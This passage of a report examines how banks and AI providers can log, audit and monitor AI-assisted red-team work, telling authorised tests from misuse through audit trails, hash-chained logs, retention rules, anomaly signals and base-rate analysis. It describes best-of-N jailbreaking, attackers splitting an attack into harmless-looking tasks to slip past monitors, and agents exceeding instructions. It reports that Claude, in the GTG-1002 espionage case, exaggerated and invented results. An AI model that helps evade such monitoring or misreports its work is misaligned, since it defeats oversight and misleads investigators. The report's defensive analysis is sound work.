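OpenAI's *Audit Logs* describes a similar interface for API customers, with 51 event types, including creating a project and creating, changing or deleting an API key. These records would help the bank find out who made a key that was later used in an attack.

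It is less clear how customers can trace Daybreak use. OpenAI's onboarding guide explains how to check that access works but doesn't mention an audit event for changing a Daybreak setting or sending a Daybreak request. An administrator could turn Daybreak on for a test project and see what appears in the log.

When the bank's software sends a request, the bank doesn't have to depend on OpenAI's log, because the `access_programs.cyber` field is part of the request. The software can save the field's value with the request ID, the model's name and the answer. The bank needs the answer to tell whether OpenAI refused the request.

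### From a model request to a connection

Suppose the bank's written permission for Friday's test is number P-31. It covers the payments test server, at the internal address 10.20.4.15, from 10 p.m. until 4 a.m. The team responsible for the server later finds an attempted break-in at 11:14 p.m. These are the relevant entries:

| Time | Where the bank finds it | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 22:58:40 | Sign-in log | Employee 4127 signs in with her security key |
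| 23:05:12 | Scheduling system | Employee 4127 starts agent 7 on the machine at 10.20.9.8, under P-31 |
| 23:14:02 | Saved model requests | Agent 7's service account sends request R-8841 from the red team's workspace, and the answer includes a command to test the login page |
| 23:14:09 | Command log | Agent 7 runs the command from R-8841 against 10.20.4.15, using port 51544 |
| 23:14:10 | Payments test server | Connection from 10.20.9.8, port 51544, to the login page |

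The investigator starts with the server and works backwards. A computer gives each open connection a port number, so the address, port and time together identify one command. The command log contains R-8841, which the investigator uses to find the prompt, the service account and the workspace. The Activity Feed confirms that the workspace had a grant. The scheduling system records which employee started the agent, and P-31 lists her as one of the two approved testers.

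If all of this matches, the connection was very probably part of the approved test. The prompt could still matter. If employee 4127 had told the agent to copy customers' records, for instance, she would have broken the terms of P-31 even though she attacked the right server at the right time.

The link between the command and the connection is the weakest, because ordinary network traffic doesn't include the model's request ID. The link also depends on the server receiving the agent's real address. If the bank sends internal traffic through a shared gateway, the server may record only the gateway's address, and the investigator will need the gateway's log as well.

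### Shared accounts, missing IDs and wrong clocks

If twelve testers share a service account and nothing records who starts each run, a run can be traced only to the account. For a run on Friday night, the sign-in log might narrow the list to the three testers who were working then, but any of them could say that one of the others started it.

If the command log doesn't include the request ID, the investigator has to match commands to requests by time:

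possible requests = requests per second × length of the time window in seconds

Suppose the red team has 20 agents, each sending a request every ten seconds. If the command must have followed its request within ten seconds, about 20 requests could have produced it. The investigator could read all 20 prompts, though several might contain similar commands. With the ID, the investigator would have only one prompt to read.

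Inaccurate clocks lengthen the period an investigator has to search. If the clock on the machine that records the commands could be three minutes fast or slow, the investigator has to search about six minutes of logs, or 720 requests. A slow clock could also make the command appear to come before the request that produced it, which might lead the investigator to rule out the right request.

Timestamp errors matter most near the start and end of the permitted period. If the server's clock is 15 minutes fast, a connection made at 3:50 a.m. appears at 4:05, after P-31 has expired. Time zones can cause larger errors. Anthropic's feed uses universal time, so a New York bank that logs local time would have two entries for the same event five hours apart in winter. The bank can avoid most of these errors by setting all its computers from the same time source and using universal time in its logs.

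Records can also fail to match when a person's email address changes, so Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* advises customers to join them by user ID. A search for the tester's new address would miss everything she did under the old one.

### Append-only and hash-chained logs

An append-only log accepts new records but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones. The bank could enforce this by letting the red team's machines add records to a separate log server but not change or delete them. Somebody who controls the server might still be able to change or delete records.

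A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the data produces a different one. Each record's fingerprint also covers the previous fingerprint:

hash of record n = H(record n, hash of record n − 1)

Suppose the log has 100 records and somebody changes the target's address in record 40. Record 40 no longer matches its fingerprint. If the person recalculates that fingerprint, record 41 no longer matches its own, and so on to the end of the log.

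Someone with full control of the log can recalculate all 61 fingerprints in a fraction of a second on a computer. The bank therefore needs to regularly give the latest fingerprint to people outside the red team, such as its internal auditors. If the auditors received the fingerprint of record 100 at midnight, they could detect a later rewrite because the log would end with a different fingerprint. They would also notice if somebody deleted the last ten records, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain.

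None of this helps with events that nobody recorded. If the tester turns off logging for ten minutes, the next record links to the last one as usual, so the chain is still valid.

Gaps can also appear without any dishonesty. Anthropic offers inference hooks, which send each prompt to the customer's inspection server before Claude processes it. If that server fails too often, Anthropic suspends the inspections and stops recording their results. Depending on the customer's settings, it either rejects the requests or lets them through uninspected. Similarly, if telemetry deliveries to a customer's log server fail, Anthropic stops sending them until an administrator turns them back on. Both changes appear in the Activity Feed, so the bank can set an alert for them.

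The bank can find other gaps only by comparing logs that different people control. A connection from agent 7's machine with no matching command suggests that logging failed or somebody else was using the machine. The bank could also compare its saved requests with its bill. Anthropic charges by the token, a small piece of text, so a bill for far more tokens than the bank logged would suggest that some requests are missing.

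### Who should control the logs

Testers and their team's administrators shouldn't be able to edit or turn off the logs of the team's work. This matters even if everyone on the team is honest, because an intruder who takes over a tester's account gets the tester's permissions and, if those include deleting logs, can remove the evidence. The security operations centre, which watches the bank's systems for attacks, would be a better owner of the logs.

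The centre's own access needs limits too. Classmethod's *Here's a summary of what you can do with Claude Enterprise's Compliance* notes that Anthropic recommends separate Compliance API keys for reading and deleting content, so that someone who steals the reading key can't use it to delete anything. The Claude for Government version of the API is read-only. Anthropic also records each use of the API, so the bank can find out who has viewed its staff's records.

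An administrator can stop a workspace from retaining future evidence, without altering existing logs, by turning on zero data retention. Anthropic's feed records this change as an event, and the bank should send that event to someone other than the administrator.

Anthropic has a similar rule for its own staff. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a "tamper-proof log" records every time a reviewer reads a customer's retained conversations, and reviewers can't change or suppress the entries. Eligible customers can add Access Transparency, a feature that reports access by Anthropic's employees in the customer's own feed, but customers without it have to rely on Anthropic's assurance.

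### The case for and against keeping prompts

Many customers don't want the provider to keep their prompts at all. Prompts from a bank's red team may contain source code and details of flaws that the bank hasn't fixed, so a stored copy would be valuable to a thief. Banks, hospitals and law firms also have legal duties that restrict who may see their information.

Under zero data retention, a provider can still check each request as it arrives, but it can't go back and compare requests. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt until one gets past the safeguards. Each version alone might look like a harmless mistake. Anthropic also reports in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that some of the misuse it saw in 2026 involved stolen business credentials, which are hard to detect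 without watching an account's traffic over time.

This is a good argument for keeping some data for a while, but it doesn't settle who should hold the data or whether the provider's staff should be able to read it.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required customers who use its most capable models to let it keep their prompts and answers for 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and the corresponding Fable models, which are Mythos models with stricter safeguards. After 30 days, Anthropic deletes the data unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. By default its staff can't read the conversations, but a small group of reviewers can look at flagged ones.

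Where the data is stored depends on how the customer reaches the model. Anthropic holds the data for its own API, while data from Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform stays with the cloud provider. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that a company with zero data retention can turn on 30-day retention for a single workspace. The bank could therefore let Anthropic keep the red team's prompts but not those from a mortgage chatbot that uses an older model.

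The Cyber Verification Program has its own retention requirement, which also applies to customers who use only Opus or Sonnet models. Customers with an exemption for Fable or Mythos don't have to meet it for internal work, whichever of the programme's models they use.

Some companies already have such an exemption for Fable. Anthropic is offering eligible customers zero data retention on Fable for their internal applications until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is ready. Together, the two policies seem to let a bank with a Fable exemption use Mythos for approved attack work while Anthropic keeps no prompts. Anthropic would then have less evidence about this work than about other uses, even though misuse here could do the most harm. Anthropic's classifiers still check the requests as they arrive, and the company can withdraw the exemption.

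For customers with zero data retention, the Compliance API doesn't capture Claude Code sessions on their staff's computers, so the bank can't ask Anthropic for a transcript after an incident. Zero data retention also doesn't cover every feature. If a tester uploads source code through Anthropic's Files API, for example, Anthropic keeps the file until somebody deletes it or it expires.

Even with retention, 30 days may be too short. Suppose a supplier discovers a break-in 45 days after it happened and asks the bank whether one of the bank's testers was responsible. Anthropic would normally have deleted the API prompts, although the sign-ins would still be in the Activity Feed. If the tester had used Claude Code through Claude Enterprise, the transcript would probably still exist, because Anthropic keeps such transcripts for six years by default.

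### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the company's claim that the protections would be equivalent to zero data retention. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers and consulted a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks.

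The bank would keep its prompts and answers in its own cloud storage, encrypted with keys that it manages. Anthropic's automated systems would examine a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or the use of stolen credentials. The systems would send any warnings directly to the bank, whose staff would investigate. No one at Anthropic would have to read the prompts. Customers can choose the storage, the encryption keys and the fully automated review separately.

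Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the bank's cloud company would charge for storing and transferring the data. Anthropic also doesn't accept new batch jobs, which process many requests together, under this form of zero data retention. Customers who manage their own keys can't make Mythos and Fable return answers in a guaranteed data format, which could make it harder to automatically turn hundreds of findings into repair tickets.

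Anthropic's technical documentation now lists the system as an option for eligible organisations on the company's own API, but its page on the Cyber Verification Program still describes general availability as forthcoming. A bank that wants to use the system for restricted work should ask whether its account qualifies before making plans that depend on it.

### Private Safety Processing

On 19 August, OpenAI promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep offering zero data retention on its most advanced models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a way to find misuse that spans several requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's announcement with Anthropic's 30-day rule.

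Under zero data retention, the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store it on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys only the customer has. In either case, automated systems look for patterns across related requests. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives its category and severity but not the prompts. The customer gets the full alert and can share more with OpenAI to appeal or help with an investigation.

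OpenAI was testing the system with early customers in August and planned to start the rollout and publish a technical paper in September. The paper doesn't appear to have come out, but OpenAI's current Daybreak guide tells customers that API projects with zero data retention "generally also require Private Safety Processing", so at least some customers must be able to use it. Approval for Daybreak doesn't include zero data retention, which customers have to arrange separately.

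Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that the design is feasible but hard to verify. A system can't detect behaviour over time without storing something, so customers need to know what it stores and where. Gogia also argued that zero data retention moves investigation work to the customer.

| Arrangement | Where the prompts and answers are | What the provider's staff can see |
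|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention without longer-term monitoring | The provider keeps no copy; the customer may save its own | No stored conversations |
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | Flagged conversations, if an approved reviewer opens them |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all three options | In the customer's cloud storage | No conversations, unless the customer shares them |
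| Private Safety Processing | On the customer's infrastructure, or encrypted on OpenAI's servers if that option is available | The category and severity of an alert |

### Who receives the warning

A customer such as a bank has good reason to act on a warning about a stolen account. It can also check a warning about one of its testers against the tester's written permission, which the provider can't do. In these cases, it makes sense to send the evidence to the customer, as long as the customer has people who can investigate it.

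This arrangement works less well if the customer is dishonest. A front company that passed the identity checks could receive a warning about its own attack, delete the stored prompts and continue more carefully. OpenAI would at least know the type and severity of the problem and could suspend the account. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain what Anthropic would learn from a warning under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, or when it would step in.

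Even at an honest bank, a tester's misconduct might stay hidden within the red team if the team's head also manages the cloud storage and receives the warnings. The bank should send the warnings to its security operations centre and have another department control deletion.

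## Spotting misuse inside approved accounts

An anomaly signal is a departure from an account's expected behaviour that raises the probability of misuse. Monitoring of approved accounts is meant to detect testers who exceed their authority, for example by attacking a supplier, and outsiders who have obtained a tester's access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists both as threats.

The system card also gives a reason to watch the lower tier closely. Daybreak Blue makes little difference to the most advanced requests but a large difference to simpler attack work. With Blue, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 90% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, up from 5%, and 66% of red-teaming requests, up from 8%. An outsider with a Blue account could therefore get help proving that a flaw is exploitable. OpenAI had said in April that more permissive access should come with stronger monitoring.

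### Five groups of signals

The approach is much older than AI models. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, quotes a 1980 report by James Anderson on "masqueraders", people using somebody else's account. Anderson suggested looking for accounts used at odd times, with unusual frequency, with unusually large amounts of data, or with unusual patterns in the programs or data used. Monitors of AI accounts can look for similar signs, and the provider can often examine the requests too.

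| Signal | Example at the bank | Innocent events that cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The tester's account appears on a new device, in a new city or with a new security key | A replacement laptop, a business trip, a lost key |
| Volume and timing | Ten times the usual number of requests, or a session at 3 a.m. | A newly published flaw, a test scheduled at night to spare customers, an agent left running |
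| Task | A developer who normally repairs code asks for a tool that steals passwords | A change of job, cover for a sick colleague, a training exercise |
| Target | An exploit names a server outside the written permission | A mistyped address, a late change to the scope, bug bounty research |
| Sequence | Over several sessions, an account maps a network, finds a flaw, tests passwords and packs up data | A full attack simulation, or an investigator retracing a real intruder's steps |

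Identity signals mostly catch outsiders. A tester who attacks the supplier from her usual laptop on a weekday afternoon won't trigger any of them, so the bank has to detect the misuse from the target or the task.

Cardiet, Abzug and colleagues (2026), in *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection*, recommend watching for accounts that reach systems they have no history with. They work for Vectra, which sells software that does this. The method works better for an accountant's login than for a red team's, because testers reach a system that is new to them on the first day of almost every authorised test.

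Some signals would rarely come from honest customers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes one such signal, a ChatGPT account registered with an email address reportedly also used to send phishing messages. The address could still have belonged to a hacked user.

Bug bounty research can explain why a user is working on an unfamiliar target, but it does not prove that the user is honest. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had broken into and extorted.

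### From a flagged message to a flagged account

OpenAI's monitor works in stages:

1. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity.
2. If it does, a slower model that can reason about the content decides which kind of threat, if any, the answer falls under, and blocks high-risk answers.
3. If an account reaches a set level of risk, OpenAI may send it for deeper automated review and, in some cases, to a person.

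Approval changes what the second stage blocks. For users outside its trusted-access programme, OpenAI restricts help with large-scale vulnerability research by agents and with developing chained exploits. Approved users can get more of this help, but OpenAI continues to monitor their use.

The third stage is needed to detect attacks made up of a sequence of routine requests, such as listing the services on a network and checking whether a password works. OpenAI assesses risk across whole operations because a user can combine permissible steps from different sessions, accounts and products into an attack. A monitor has to connect the requests to detect such an attack, which is harder if the provider doesn't keep prompts.

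An AI agent may also exceed its authority inside an approved account. OpenAI runs a separate monitor on GPT-6 Astra that checks an agent's reasoning and actions for signs that it has gone beyond the user's instructions. The monitor can pause or end the conversation, and business customers can have its alerts sent to their own security teams. OpenAI warns that the monitor can miss such cases and that an agent may do harm before the monitor intervenes.

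This monitor compares the agent with its instructions, so it wouldn't necessarily object if the tester told the agent to attack the supplier.

### Why ordinary security work is a hard baseline

A card company can spot a stolen credit card partly because most people shop in the same places every month. Security testers have much less of a routine. A bank's red team might spend two weeks writing a report and then send thousands of requests in a weekend because somebody disclosed a serious flaw on Friday.

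The content of the requests doesn't help much in spotting misuse either. OpenAI says it may act against accounts that repeatedly try to chain exploits or search for vulnerabilities on a large scale, but a Daybreak Red customer may do both every week with approval.

People responding to an attack are even harder to tell from intruders. They work through the night on machines they have never used, and they paste the attacker's malicious code into the model. Their behaviour is therefore most unusual when interrupting them would do the most harm.

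A new account also has little history to compare with. A few weeks of work by a small team with Specialized Access may not include an emergency. If an outsider was using the account during those weeks, the baseline for normal use would include the outsider's work.

The bank can detect misuse better by comparing account activity with planned work as well as past activity. If permission P-31 allows an attack on the payments test server from 10 p.m. on Friday, a burst of exploit requests at 11 p.m. is expected, even if the team has never worked on a Friday night, but the same burst on Thursday needs an explanation. The provider doesn't normally have the bank's plans, so it may raise an alert on both nights.

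### One million sessions and 100 attackers

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if misuse is rare. As an illustration, suppose a provider's approved users open 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are hostile, and its detector catches 95% of hostile sessions and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. The detector would flag 95 hostile sessions and 9,999 honest ones.

true alerts = 100 × 95% = 95

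false alerts = 999,900 × 1% = 9,999

Fewer than one alert in 100 is real. If each takes 15 minutes to review, the provider needs about 2,500 hours of staff time to find the 95 hostile sessions. The table shows what happens if the provider reduces the false-alarm rate without catching fewer attackers:

| Honest sessions wrongly flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
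|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 95 | about 10 | 90% |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, only about 1% of alerts would be real, even if all 100 hostile sessions were caught instead of 95.

This is Axelsson's base-rate argument, named after the common mistake of ignoring how rare something is when interpreting a test for it. Axelsson imagined a small computer network that produced 1,000,000 log records a day, with two break-ins affecting ten records each. Even if a detector caught all 20 records, two-thirds of its alarms would be real only if it wrongly flagged no more than about one in 100,000 honest records. With 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected the person on duty to start ignoring them all.

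Axelsson assumed these numbers instead of measuring them, and the argument applies best to attacks that are over quickly. If an outsider uses a stolen account for weeks, the provider has many chances to notice. A strict detector that caught only 20% of hostile sessions would still have about a 99% chance of catching an intruder who opened 20 of them:

chance of at least one alert = 1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 99%

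That calculation assumes each session gives the detector an independent chance to catch misuse. If the detector misses one session because the work looks normal, it will probably miss similar sessions too. It may also raise its first alert long after the damage is done.

### Combining signals

Several weak signals together can be strong evidence. A signal's likelihood ratio is the fraction in Bayes' rule: the chance of seeing the signal in a hostile session divided by the chance of seeing it in an honest one. If the signals are independent, the ratios multiply:

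odds after = odds before × first ratio × second ratio

Two signals are independent here if, among honest sessions, seeing one doesn't make the other more likely, and the same is true among hostile sessions.

Suppose all 100 hostile sessions in the illustration come from outsiders using stolen access. Half of them involve a new device and half involve a new city, compared with 2% of honest sessions in each case. Each signal has a ratio of 50% ÷ 2%, or 25. Multiplying the two ratios gives 625, which would raise the odds of misuse from 1:10,000 to 1:16.

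But a tester who takes a borrowed laptop on a business trip produces both signals at once. If they appear together in 40% of hostile sessions and 1% of honest ones, the correct likelihood ratio is 40, and the odds that the session is hostile are 1 to 250. Multiplying the separate ratios counted the same trip twice and made the odds nearly 16 times too high.

The provider can avoid this mistake by measuring how often signals occur together. It can also count signals with a common cause only once. For example, a consultant visiting a new client will appear in a new city and attack a new target on the same day. The common cause isn't always obvious, though.

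The table continues the example with evidence that doesn't depend on where the tester is:

| New evidence | Chance if hostile | Chance if honest | Ratio | Odds of misuse afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New device and new city | 40% | 1% | 40 | 1 to 250 |
| Target outside the written permission | 50% | 1% | 50 | 1 to 5 |
| The tester says the session isn't hers | 100% | 0.5% | 200 | 40 to 1 |

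After the first two rows, an innocent explanation is still five times as likely as misuse. A phone call to the tester then almost settles the question, though there is a small chance that she has forgotten an agent she left running.

The call works only against an outsider. If the tester herself is attacking the supplier, she can truthfully say the session is hers, so the bank would need to ask whoever approved the test.

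### The November 2025 espionage case

The best-known case of attackers posing as security testers began with public accounts, before either company had a trusted-access programme. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

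The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive tests. Their software gave Claude separate technical tasks, each legitimate-looking by itself. The operators relied mostly on ordinary open-source testing tools. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning a system to attacking it.

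Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 because of what it calls the "sustained nature of the attack". At its busiest, the group sent thousands of requests, at several operations a second. Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out the full extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations.

The volume and persistence of the group's work exposed it, although its stated purpose sounded respectable. The same signals would be weaker evidence of misuse in an approved account, since a real testing firm could run agents at that speed against several clients' systems. Anthropic's report doesn't state how long the group had been active before detection, or how many legitimate accounts the same detection methods flagged.

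The case also shows why an investigator shouldn't rely on a model's description of an attack without checking it. Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. If a transcript from the bank's account describes a successful break-in at the supplier, the investigator still needs the supplier's records to confirm it.

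### Stolen keys and banned accounts

Anthropic's September 2026 report is closer to the problem of an outsider in an approved account. It covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, several involving API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. One attacker used a customer's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Another attacker, who was politically motivated, used only stolen keys for a month, tracked 42 target organisations and got inside at least 14. Anthropic notes that activity on a stolen key appears under the real owner's name.

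In those two cases, the thieves kept going for weeks. The report doesn't show when Anthropic first noticed them, so the delay may be due to slow detection, a long investigation or both.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models in this period, though some may have gone undetected. But it found groups trying to gain access to restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. One group tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

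*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) looks for patterns in 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, chosen because they had enough detail to classify. It records 13,873 uses of known attack techniques and scores each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on who the user appeared to be, how much the model contributed, and how much harm the activity caused or could have caused.

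The number of techniques an account used was only weakly correlated with its risk score (0.27), accounting for about 7% of the variation. Technical skill was a slightly better predictor, with a correlation of 0.28. GTG-1002 got the maximum score with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more.

The strongest marker was lateral movement, which means going from one computer to others inside a network. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all 832 accounts. Some of this difference may come from the scoring, because Guru and colleagues give lateral movement one of the highest risk weights.

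These figures can't serve as likelihood ratios for approved accounts, because everyone in the study had already been caught breaking the rules. To calculate a ratio for lateral movement, a provider would also need to know how often approved red teams ask for help with it. They probably ask often, since an attack simulation usually tests how far an intruder could get.

OpenAI's threat reports have a similar limitation. By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks in under two years, including those behind scams and influence operations as well as cyberattacks, according to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers may use different companies' models at different stages. A provider might then see only the harmless stages.

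### Missing error rates

A bank deciding how much to trust a provider's monitoring would want to know how many hostile sessions the monitoring misses and how many legitimate ones it flags. Threat reports don't provide either number, because they describe only the misuse that somebody found.

OpenAI evaluates its misuse monitor on a deliberately difficult set of examples, including borderline cases from real traffic, conversations supplied by its investigators, and synthetic cases. Such a set is useful for comparing two monitors, but it can't show how often either would interrupt an approved red team during a normal week.

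The companies' programme announcements give little useful information about approved accounts in particular. In August OpenAI promised better monitoring for Daybreak within weeks, but gave no error rates. Anthropic says it is trying to reduce mistaken blocks of approved work, but does not say how common they are.

Good test results wouldn't settle the question either. Axelsson raised this concern about intrusion detectors that achieved low false-alarm rates in a 1998 study, because their developers had been able to practise on data very similar to the test data. A detector trained on last year's red-team sessions might have the same advantage in a test and then do worse when the testers start using a new model.

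For each tier, providers could publish how many sessions they flagged, how many a person reviewed and how many turned out to be misuse. This would show what share of flagged sessions were misuse, but not how much misuse went unnoticed. To estimate the misuse they missed, providers could also have people review a random sample of unflagged sessions from customers who allow it. However, if 100 in 1,000,000 sessions were hostile, a random sample of 10,000 would contain only one hostile session on average.

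### Extra verification and human review

If an alert is probably false, the first response should be a quick check. When the bank tester's account appears on a new device, OpenAI or the bank's login system could ask her to use her security key again. This would take her only a few seconds, and a thief with a copied session cookie couldn't do it.

Having the tester log in again doesn't show that she has permission to attack the supplier. If the target or task raised the concern, the bank should check the written permission and speak to the person who approved it. If the bank suspects the tester herself, it shouldn't rely on her explanation alone.

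Providers can also restrict an account without closing it. When OpenAI assesses an account as higher risk, it can make the model refuse most dual-use requests that it would normally allow. OpenAI may block or slow requests even from approved Daybreak users, or send them to a different model. The bank's tester could then carry on with ordinary programming while somebody investigates the alert.

If an alert goes to a human reviewer, the rest of the conversation may show that a suspicious request belongs to a malware investigation. The conversation may not show who owns the target, though, so the reviewer may still have to contact the bank.

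Reviewers should record whether an alert was false and, if so, why. Erbacher argues in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that false alarms deserve the same depth of analysis as real ones. If 300 of last month's false alerts came from testers with replacement laptops, for example, the bank could send the provider a list of newly issued devices or give the new-device signal less weight.

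### When to suspend access

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is expensive when attackers are rare, but that a detector is useless if everybody ignores it. The paper proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond.

Waiting lets the provider collect more evidence, but it also gives attackers time to do a lot of damage. In one case in Anthropic's September report, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so a review started the next morning would have been too late to prevent the takeover.

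A simple rule compares the odds of misuse with the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suspend access if:

odds of misuse > cost of interrupting an honest user ÷ cost of letting misuse continue

Suppose interrupting an ordinary test would cost the bank $10,000 in lost work and continued misuse would cost $500,000. The bank should suspend access if the odds of misuse are higher than 1 to 50. In the earlier example, a new device and a new city gave odds of 1 to 250, which wouldn't justify suspension, but the unapproved target raised them to 1 to 5, which would.

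Now suppose the account belongs to a defender who is trying to remove an intruder from the payments system, and an interruption would cost $250,000. The threshold rises to 1 to 2, so odds of 1 to 5 no longer justify suspension. The bank should phone the defender instead. If the defender says the session isn't theirs, the odds become 40 to 1, which is high enough to justify cutting it off even during the emergency.

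These amounts are invented, and the rule assumes that suspension would prevent all the harm. If an intruder is already inside the bank's systems, a defender's account is more likely than usual to have been stolen, so the bank shouldn't simply turn off its alerts until the incident is over. It could instead keep someone available at any hour to answer the provider's questions, and give the defenders a second tool in case they lose access to the first.

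The provider should suspend as little access as possible. If a thief is using one API key, cancelling that key stops the thief and leaves the bank's other programs running. Suspending the whole organisation's access makes more sense if the provider suspects that the organisation itself is dishonest, or can't tell which credentials the thief has.

### Appealing a mistake

Because so many false alarms are possible, approved users need a quick way to challenge a decision. OpenAI tells customers to contact Support if it unexpectedly blocks a clearly defensive request. It asks for the error message, the request ID, the time, a short description of the task and whether the customer is authorised to test the system. It also tells them not to send exploit targets or confidential third-party data unless asked.

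This protects the customer, but it leaves out the target's address, which a reviewer would need in order to check the work against a written permission. At first, the reviewer has only the customer's word that the work is authorised, and an attacker could make the same claim. To get more information, the reviewer would have to ask through a secure channel.

Losing access altogether is harder to reverse, as some Blue users found after OpenAI's verification fault in August. Anthropic's programme page doesn't set out an appeal procedure or a deadline for customers who lose access.

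A useful appeal would go to someone who didn't make the original decision and can restore access provisionally. The bank could supply the written permission, the tester's record of the session and the name of the person responsible for the target. For a routine test, an answer within a day or two might be soon enough. A defender in the middle of an attack needs an answer within minutes, so the bank should get an emergency contact from the provider in advance.

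## Telling an authorised AI-driven test from an attack on the same network

Defenders who see an attack on one of their servers may not know whose account, if any, is behind it, whereas a provider that suspects misuse starts with an account. A bank's security operations centre, for example, can face this problem whenever the bank's own red team runs an agent.

Suppose an alert at 1:20 a.m. on Saturday reports that someone is using 10.20.9.8, a machine inside the bank, to try to exploit the login page of the payments test server. The red team may be running an AI agent on that machine, or an intruder may have taken it over.

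### Deconfliction in human red teaming

Checking whether suspicious activity belongs to an authorised test is called deconfliction, and it is much older than AI agents. The US Department of Defense covers it in its instruction on military cyber red teams. SpecterOps, a security testing firm, tells testers to expect a call from any system owner who notices them but can't identify them. For each enquiry, its software records whether the activity was the testers' and how long they took to answer, because a slow or vague answer wastes the defenders' time.

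The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets detailed rules for simulated attacks on financial firms. Testers attack live production systems, and the defenders, known as the blue team, don't know that a test is coming. Regulation Tomorrow's *Eurosystem updates TIBER-EU framework to align with DORA* (2025) reported that the update brought the framework into line with the EU's law on financial firms' digital resilience.

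A separate control team knows about the test. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025), the team should be as small as possible and independent of both the attackers and the defenders. Its lead has authority over the whole test and a deputy who is available at all times. A senior executive on the team handles problems that the lead can't settle.

If the blue team detects the testers, it will probably treat them as real attackers. The control team normally lets this happen, because the response is part of the test. It steps in if the defenders are about to cause unwanted damage or involve outsiders, for example by shutting down critical servers or calling the police. The control team lead then pauses the test and reveals as little as possible so that the test can continue later.

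GitLab, a software company, lets more people ask. GitLab's *Red Team Rules of Engagement* describes a private chat channel called "is-this-the-redteam", where security directors and more senior staff can ask about suspicious activity. Other managers can submit a request. When someone asks in the channel, the red team pauses its secret operations until it can give a definite answer. If the activity was its own, a plan written beforehand determines what happens next:

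- The operation continues in secret, and an informed colleague keeps the response under control.
- The red team reveals the operation and continues in the open.
- The defenders learn only that this activity was a test, and the red team gives up its access to the affected systems.
- The operation ends.

The bank could combine these practices in a register of tests. The entry for written permission P-31, which covers Friday night's test, might look like this:

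| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Payments test server, 10.20.4.15 |
| Source | 10.20.9.8 |
| Time | 10 p.m. Friday to 4 a.m. Saturday |
| People and program | Two named testers, including employee 4127; agent 7 and its service account |
| Allowed actions | Run exploits and read one harmless file; no changes to records and no use of customers' accounts |
| Contact | Control team lead or deputy, by phone |
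| Stop procedure | Stop agent 7, disable its service account, disconnect 10.20.9.8 |

### What AI agents change

A human tester who sets off an alert can usually stop and answer the phone, but an agent keeps working while people look for someone to ask whether the activity is authorised. If eight agents each send one request a second and getting an answer takes 15 minutes, they send 7,200 requests in that time.

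Running eight agents at once is realistic. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents and ten human professionals on a university network of about 8,000 machines. Their own system, ARTEMIS, ran up to eight sub-agents at once, and when a scan turned up something interesting, it immediately sent a sub-agent to investigate. By contrast, one of the human testers noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it.

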